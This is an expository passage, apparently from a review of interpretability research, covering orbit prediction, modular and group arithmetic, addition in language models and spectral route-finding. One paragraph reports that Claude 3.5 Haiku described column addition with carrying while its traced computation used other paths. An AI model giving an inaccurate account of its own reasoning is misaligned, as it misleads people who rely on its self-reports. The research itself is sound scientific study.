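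They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct answer was m₁m₂/r². The method returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems:

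| Sample | Formula for the size of the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't include the distance. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

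Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, and if no simple formula fits well, the result may depend on small details of the sample. The table shows that the network's predictions follow no simple law, but we can't tell from it what the network calculates, and we shouldn't conclude that the network contains five strange laws of gravity.

The size of the force is also a problematic thing to ask for, because it is proportional to the planet's mass. In these simulations, the planets don't affect one another and barely move their star, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. Even someone who knew Newton's laws couldn't calculate the force from the path alone. But this doesn't explain all the failures. In the experiment on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces along each path so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the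 mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and the fitted law was m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

### Smooth positions, noise and short contexts

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from a few choices in how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. These choices determine the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some solutions before others.

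The first problem is that positions are rounded to 7,000 possible values. Each value is a separate token, and before training the network has no information that token 3,000 is close to token 3,001. Liu and colleagues tried to predict each token's true coordinate from its learned representation in the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, and got an r² of about 0.86. This is good enough to place a planet roughly, but it turns a circular orbit into a blurred cloud of points. With coordinates this imprecise, the network can hardly calculate the distance to the sun accurately, let alone its inverse square.

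Using fewer tokens improves the map but makes the positions coarser. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors that accumulate when the network uses its own predictions as input, until the planet may fall into the sun or fly away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every size of training set they tried.

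The network still didn't learn Newton's law. That required a third change, which was to restrict how many past positions the network could use. If the time between observations Δt is short enough, two positions are sufficient to calculate the next one:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{r_t^{3}}\,\vec r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

Here M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one is the pull of gravity. In Liu and colleagues' simulations GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so a planet at distance 1 ends up about 0.04 closer to the sun than it would without gravity. A network given many positions can instead compute the shape of the whole ellipse and continue along it.

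Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both solutions, and reported the best score from any layer:

| Positions available | Force (r²) | Shape of the ellipse (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The probes for shape covered the ellipse's length and width, and a vector that gives the direction of the planet's closest approach and how stretched the orbit is. The networks with a long context also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A researcher who picked the network with the lowest error would therefore get Kepler's solution rather than Newton's.

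The score of 0.999 is weaker evidence for Newton's solution than it appears. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions. A network given two of these positions has to produce the third, so a linear probe could recover the components of the force from them even if the network never calculated a force as a separate step. (The probe couldn't recover the overall size of the force this way, and the approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the sun.) The evidence for the ellipse doesn't have this problem, because no weighted sum of positions gives an ellipse's length or width. Intervening on the supposed force would provide more convincing evidence, but the study relies on probes.

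Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem by using one planet at a time, a single time interval and the same GM for every orbit, so their network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They did not run Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test on this network. They speculate that a network with Newton's solution would cope better with situations unlike those in training, which would be the main practical reason to prefer it.

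### Whether an ellipse is an alien concept

A network that fits ellipses lacks Newton's concept of force, but its concept isn't alien. Experts described orbits as ellipses before Newton, and physicists had already named and defined the quantities that Liu and colleagues found. By Freiesleben's criterion, the long-context network therefore converged on a human concept, though not the one that researchers now consider the deeper explanation. It is less clear whether the original network of Vafa and colleagues also fits ellipses, because its map of positions is so poor and nobody seems to have probed it for the shape of the ellipses.

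It's also questionable whether learning Newton's law would have helped either network predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. They left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and Newton's law could not have improved the predictions. The same is true of Liu and colleagues' orbits, which each involved a single planet. In a real solar system, the planets slightly disturb each other's orbits, so a fixed ellipse is only an approximation and representing forces would improve a network's predictions. Neither study trained a network on orbits disturbed in this way.

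## Clock arithmetic and the trigonometry that small networks use

Researchers can check an explanation of a network much more completely in arithmetic than in games or planetary motion. Addition modulo p means adding two numbers, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with p = 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can check a proposed explanation against the network's answer for every pair. Small networks trained on this task use a quite different method from a person, who would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

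### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the questions for p = 113. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, like the squares in Othello-GPT's input, so the network started with no information that 3 and 4 are neighbours. It soon fitted its training questions but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

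Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights and activations. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the point's coordinates. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and a full turn changes nothing, so the remainder takes care of itself. To get the coordinates of the combined angle, the network uses two standard identities, with x = 2πka/p and y = 2πkb/p:

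$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

The attention layer and the neurons after it compute these products. The last step compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c, which gets the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4° apart. The number 3 lies at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 6 lies at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22 and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9°, exactly where 2 lies, and the scores are highest there:

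| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer leads by 0.38. With p = 113, the numbers sit much closer together on the circle. The neighbours of the right answer score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, so the lead is only about 0.0015. Another frequency would not increase the lead, because it only rearranges the numbers on the circle. For k = 14, for example, each number sits next to the ones that differ from it by 8. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so it would have to multiply these scores by about 3,000 to make the right answer 100 times as likely as either neighbour. This would take large weights, and the training included weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero.

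The network used five frequencies instead and added their scores. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five frequencies count equally, the scores are:

| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
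| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The strongest wrong answers are the two that are off by 16, and the right answer's lead over them has grown to 2.4. Doubling the scores would now be enough to make the right answer 100 times as likely as either of them.

Nanda and colleagues have good evidence that the network works this way. Cosines of the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in its scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions clearly worse. Removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70%, so the network doesn't need the rest. Four more training runs produced the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies themselves differed.

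Accuracy rises suddenly, but the process behind it is gradual. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training if it used only its final five frequencies. This restricted performance began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before the network's actual answers did. From about 9,400 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which need larger weights than the circles do. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok. Barez and colleagues still give this account in their 2026 review, and add that a theory of competition between memorising and general solutions correctly predicted two further effects. The pressure to keep weights small therefore seems to be part of why the network ended up with mathematics that people recognise rather than a list of memorised answers.

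### The pizza method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock and describe an alternative. They trained networks for p = 59, including one with constant attention, which can add information from the two inputs but not multiply it. This network also placed numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint between the two points:

$$\tfrac12(\cos x+\cos y,\ \sin x+\sin y)=\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{x+y}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{x+y}{2}\right)$$

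The midpoint's direction is half the combined angle, which nearly determines the answer. But the factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Modulo 7, for example, 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 both equal 2, but their midpoints lie in opposite directions. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name pizza.

To treat opposite slices alike, the network needs absolute values. These are easy for neurons that replace negative numbers with zero, since two such neurons, one given x and the other −x, add up to |x|. The combination |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, so it also doubles the angle back to its full size. The resulting score is

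$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs, even though that distance has no bearing on the answer. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor is 0.22, and the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08. If the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and all the answers get nearly equal scores. Additional circles help because inputs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly.

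For each of this network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like decent support for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. The networks tended to learn the pizza when their attention was mostly constant and the clock when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention supplies the multiplication the clock requires, whereas extra width mainly strengthens the other layers, which suit the pizza better. The training questions were the same throughout, so here the architecture determined which method a network learned.

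The comparison covers only networks that placed the numbers almost perfectly on circles. Just 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers met this strict criterion. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. The clock and the pizza may therefore not be the most common solutions, although they are the best understood.

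### One procedure or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem lets us recover a number from several remainders. Suppose we want to find a number modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10.

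A neuron can compute such a remainder if its frequency divides p. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same height at any two numbers that differ by 6, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset. But 59 and 113 are prime, so a wave never repeats exactly. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring numbers on the neuron's circle. They prove that neurons with wave-shaped weights are active only on approximate cosets, or on combinations of them in deeper layers. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several together identify the correct one.

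They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their formula guarantees that six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.6 over every other. If p were ten times larger, eight would be enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, with one exception they can't explain. Networks with one hidden layer that receive the bare symbols, without learned coordinates for each number, use every available frequency, about p/2.

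The networks' method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem less closely than its name suggests. In the theorem, each remainder leaves several candidates, and only the combination determines the answer. When p is prime, a single circle already distinguishes all the answers, though very faintly, so the other circles add reliability rather than missing information. The shared description also leaves out whether a network uses the pizza method, which performs poorly on opposite inputs. Predicting which questions will be hard for the network requires that detail.

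In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, members of the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later compared hundreds of networks for p = 59. They found that the neurons receive almost the same midpoints with ordinary attention as with constant attention, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. They concluded that the clock does not occur naturally in practice, a stronger claim than the group had made before.

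This probably goes too far. The two kinds of network still differ greatly on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own results, and some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention contain a clock-like term. The original network for p = 113 also doesn't fit a pure pizza. Cosines and sines of the combined angle explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in what its output layer reads from the neurons, whereas the pizza's extra factor would limit this to 8/π², or about 81%. The clock and the pizza may be two ends of a range, as Zhong and colleagues suspected when they suggested that some networks are hybrids.

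A network doesn't need to multiply its inputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a simple network can add correctly if each neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b, with random shifts, and replaces negative results with zero. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The waves don't depend on the usual training method either, since *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) found them in a network trained by a different procedure.

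### Shuffling cards: representations or cosets

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them, where every combination can be undone. Another example is the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. We combine two rearrangements by doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of several groups and explained the results with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. For addition modulo p, the rotations by 2πka/p form an irreducible representation for each frequency k, so the clock is a special case.

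In the method Chughtai and colleagues propose, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, whose trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least as large as that of any other element's matrix. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which is twice the clock's score. In a network trained on the five-card shuffles, the traces from only two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores.

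Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same architecture and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the network tests simpler properties of the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in position 1 to position 5. All the shuffles that do so form a coset. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from position 1 to position m, and the second moves the card in position n to position 5. The combined shuffle then moves the card from 1 to 5 exactly when m = n. A neuron can test this by adding a number that depends on m to one that depends on n, chosen so that they cancel if m and n are equal. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and their results determine the combined shuffle, so the network doesn't have to multiply matrices.

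The same weights could support both accounts because the two methods can produce the same scores. Suppose a network gives each candidate one point for every card that the candidate and the true combined shuffle send to the same place. The right candidate gets 5 points, and one with two cards swapped gets 3. For the representation that best matched the scores in Chughtai and colleagues' network, the trace equals this number of points minus 1. A good match with the traces is therefore no evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues also show that activations constant on cosets are concentrated in particular representations, so finding this concentration doesn't favour either account.

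Stander and colleagues looked for evidence to distinguish the coset account from the matrix account. In more than 99% of the neurons, the activations depended at least partly on the cosets of some subgroup, and in the vast majority they depended on almost nothing else. If the coset account is right, a neuron's output depends mainly on whether the two numbers cancel, so the network should still work if both signs are reversed but fail if only one is. Average accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one reversed. They also replaced the neurons' usual rule with the absolute value, which separates zero from everything else more cleanly. The prediction error fell, although the network had never trained with this rule, and the matrix account does not predict that result. The only matrix multiplication they found was for the representation that records whether a shuffle is even or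 odd, whose matrices are single numbers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, largely reconciled the two accounts by finding a structure that both had missed. For each representation it uses, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron that tracks where one of the five vectors goes draws on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, but has only five possible values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues found. More generally, a full matrix distinguishes an element from all others except those that share its matrix, while the position of one moved vector identifies only a coset (*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*,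 2026).

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. For 45% of their five-card networks, that minimum was at least 95%, and the program ran three times faster than checking every pair of shuffles. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The remaining networks may do something the explanation leaves out, or the calculation may be too cautious for them.

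*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation of why networks learn representations. It proves that for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. Within that representation, the neuron keeps only a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, which seems to fit Wu and colleagues' finding that neurons track individual vectors. The proof assumes that neurons square their input and that the network sees every possible pair during training, so it doesn't cover the sudden generalisation in the earlier experiments. For addition, He and colleagues show that each neuron ends up with the frequency that happened to be strongest in it at the start, which helps to explain why separate runs end up with different frequencies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists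 the choice of representations as an open problem for groups in which order matters.

### How human the solution is

Trigonometric identities, cosets and representations are all human expert concepts that mathematicians knew long before anyone trained these networks. The complete procedure is less familiar, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the one they found. The networks combine known ideas in a new way, much as AlphaZero does in the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from it, but here researchers can write down the combination exactly.

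Nobody teaches addition this way, because it replaces one easy sum with many multiplications of decimals. A network doesn't have the easy sum available, since it starts with arbitrary symbols instead of quantities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the circle with a slide rule, which lays numbers out along a line, and calls the circle "a smarter way". The circle is smarter for this task because a line would need an extra step to wrap around.

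These networks also lack an idea that children learn before addition, that numbers come in a fixed order. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers next to 0 are 8 and 105. This order works as well as the usual one because multiplying every number in a correct sum by 14 gives another correct sum modulo 113. Nothing in the training questions distinguishes the two orders, much as with black and white in Othello. Large language models learn about numbers from text in which the usual order matters, so their methods of addition may be quite different.

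Researchers could recognise the circles because the mathematics to describe them already existed. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations rose and fell periodically, and they used a Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a signal into waves, to show that only a few frequencies were involved. The networks that arrange their numbers along other curves solve the same task, and their methods might look just as simple to someone who knew how to describe them.

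## Algorithms found in networks that add, find routes and plan

People have textbook methods for addition, route-finding and planning, which can be compared with what a network learned. Unlike small networks trained only on clock arithmetic, language models are trained on many explanations of how to add, so they could have learned the method taught in schools.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same sum. The paper describes the model's activations with sparse features and maps which features affect which others.

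They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and they support a total near 92. The other path computes the exact last digit. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which supports answers that end in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together determine the answer. Neither path carries a 1, and neither needs to as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

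The last-digit path is partly familiar, since most people also know the sums of one-digit numbers by heart. The researchers tested the feature for 6 and 9 in a very different text, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, so the feature affects the answer even though the text never states the addition.

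When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features, so the explanation was wrong. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding emerged because it produced correct predictions. A textbook explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the textbook method. In this case the model had to answer in one word. If it had written out the steps first, they would have become part of its input and might have influenced the answer.

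### Numbers on a helix

Anthropic's features show what each path responds to, but not how a network encodes a number in the first place. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in three open models with six to eight billion parameters. The models correctly added between 77% and 98% of pairs of numbers below 100. Their activations for a number a roughly fit the formula

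$$h_a \approx C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\quad\text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where C is a fitted matrix and the cosine and sine appear once for each value of T. The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle that repeats after T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spring.

If the model adds the two angles on each circle, it gets the position of the sum:

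| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circle of 10 gives the last digit, while the circle of 100 and the line give the size. This fits the two paths in Claude well, although the models are different.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with those the formula predicts for the right one. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, this raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the right number's real activations and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose compression with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula can't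 fit just any data. The helix formula did worse than the general-purpose compression on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that the models' representation of numbers has further structure.

In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers to the last position of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock method, but small networks can also combine angles without multiplying, so the title of their paper slightly overstates their evidence.

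### Rules, or one procedure?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had drawn an apparently opposite conclusion from some of the same models. For each of the four basic operations, they looked at the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Given 226 − 68, a neuron that follows the second rule slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range, including the correct one, 158. Many such small contributions add up to an answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and contrast it with a proper algorithm and with memorised answers.

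Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems the rule applies to by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers in effect reads the circle of 2, and one that responds to sums ending in 5 reads the circle of 10. A rule about a range could come from the line or the circle of 100. The rules may therefore be a neuron-by-neuron view of a calculation on circles, much as the local rules in Othello-GPT combine to represent a board. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of the mechanism, and there is some evidence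 for this. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values predicted from the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

Newer work gives stronger evidence for a single procedure. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, calculates 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it arranges the months in a circle, it does not move six places around that circle, as a small network trained on clock arithmetic would.

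The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt to another. When they copied the part that holds the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the number they expected, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never named a month. On questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Activations copied from these questions still produced the right total, 30 in this example, in 63% of tests.

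Most of the addition happens in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, works through 6 + 8. The group for the circle of 2 gets 0, and the groups for 5 and 10 both get 4. These results show only that the sum ends in 4, so longer circles are needed to distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

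As in clock arithmetic, the extra circles help separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 but opposite each other on the circle of 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons for the circle of 2, the model became more likely to give answers off by one.

These neurons may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's input. For questions about times and dates, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number to add. The clock method requires this kind of multiplication. In ordinary addition problems, however, both weighted sums in every neuron mix the two numbers being added, so the match with the clock method is less clear. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the circles about ten times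 their natural size to steer the model's answers, which suggests that something else in the network contributes.

The periods of these circles fit base ten, unlike the arbitrary frequencies in networks trained only on clock arithmetic. This human convention almost certainly came from the training text. Further training seems to build on it, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning sharpened the base-10 circles already in Llama 3.1 8B.

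Column addition also uses base ten, but it works for numbers of any length, and there is no evidence that these circles do. The models in these open-model studies all read each tested number as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read one digit at a time might learn something different, perhaps closer to column addition.

### Shortest paths without counting steps

A route-finding problem can be written as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard textbook method, always finds a shortest path. It works outwards from the start, which it gives a distance of 0. It then repeatedly takes the nearest node it hasn't yet dealt with, calculates the distance to each neighbour through that node, and keeps the result if it is the shortest so far. When it reaches the target, it traces the route back.

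Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. Each input lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the network outputs the nodes along the route. It answered 99.42% of 500,000 questions about new graphs correctly. One-layer networks couldn't learn the task.

The network's first layer gives each edge a position in space, placing edges close together if they are near each other in the graph. In the second layer, one attention head (a part of the layer that selects which tokens to draw on) draws on the edges that touch the current node, and another draws on those that touch the target. The network seems to choose the edge at the current node that lies closest to an edge at the target. The researchers found no evidence of a method like Dijkstra's.

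The positions resemble a construction from spectral graph theory, a branch of mathematics that studies graphs through matrices. First, one builds the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and links two of them if those edges meet. The normalised Laplacian of the line graph is a matrix with the entries

$$\bar L_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i=j\\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are linked}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

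where d is the number of links at a node. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small non-zero eigenvalues change gradually across a graph, so linked nodes tend to have similar entries. These entries can therefore serve as coordinates.

Suppose five towns A, B, C, D and E lie on a ring road, in that order, and we want to go from A to C. Every road meets two others, so each row of the Laplacian has a 1 for the road itself and −½ for each of its neighbours. We number the roads AB, BC, CD, DE and EA from 0 to 4 and give road j the value cos(72°j). The matrix then turns this value into

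$$\cos(72^\circ j)-\tfrac12\left[\cos(72^\circ(j+1))+\cos(72^\circ(j-1))\right]=(1-\cos 72^\circ)\cos(72^\circ j)$$

So the cosines form an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue of 0.69 is the smallest above zero. The sines form another with the same eigenvalue. If we use both as coordinates, the five roads lie evenly around a circle. The roads at A are AB and EA, and those at C are BC and CD. On a circle of radius 1, the distances between them are:

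| | BC | CD |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| EA | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The smallest distance belongs to AB, so the first step is to B. From there, BC touches the target and so has distance 0. The second step is therefore to C, and the route is A, B, C. Dijkstra's algorithm would find the same route by counting steps from A, labelling B and E with distance 1 and then C with distance 2, whereas the spectral method doesn't count steps.

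The procedure can choose a longer route if it uses too few coordinates. If we used only the cosines, EA and BC would both have the value 0.31, so the distance between them would be 0. The procedure would then step to E and take the longer route.

Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32% of their test cases, almost matching the network's accuracy. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the researchers used more for the others. They seem to have added eigenvectors for each graph until the program found a shortest path. This would give the program an advantage, because it requires knowing when an answer is right, which the network isn't told. Even with similar accuracy, the program and the network may fail on different graphs.

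The evidence from inside the network is mostly correlational. Distances between edges in the network's first layer correlated at 0.92 with distances in the spectral construction. The match can't be exact because the network reads the edges in order, so it positions early edges without information about later ones. To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged over 100 shuffled versions of each graph. A more convincing test would be to change the position the network gives to one edge and see whether the network takes the turn that the procedure predicts.

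Cohen and colleagues tested one prediction, that the network can represent the whole Laplacian only if it has more activations per token than the graph has edges. A graph with 10 nodes can have up to 45 edges. Networks with 64 or more activations per token learned the task, and one with 32 failed. The smaller network succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges but not when they could have 35. This fits their account, though a small network might also struggle with larger graphs for other reasons.

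*Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow* (Cheng, Carin and Sra, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can compute the eigenvectors of a graph's Laplacian. Its construction improves the answer over repeated steps. Cohen and colleagues' network has only one layer in which to place the edges, so it may learn an approximation that needs less computation but preserves which edges are close.

Eigenvectors of a Laplacian are a human expert concept, but Cohen and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm that used them on the line graph to find routes. The network's mistakes also suggest that it relies on approximate distances. They mostly occur when many other routes are only slightly longer than the shortest one, which would hardly affect Dijkstra's algorithm. Other networks have learned more step-by-step methods. Cohen and colleagues cite a six-layer transformer, trained to find paths in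 trees, that repeats a similar operation in each layer. Their own network has only two layers, which may be too few for a step-by-step search.

### Looking ahead in chess

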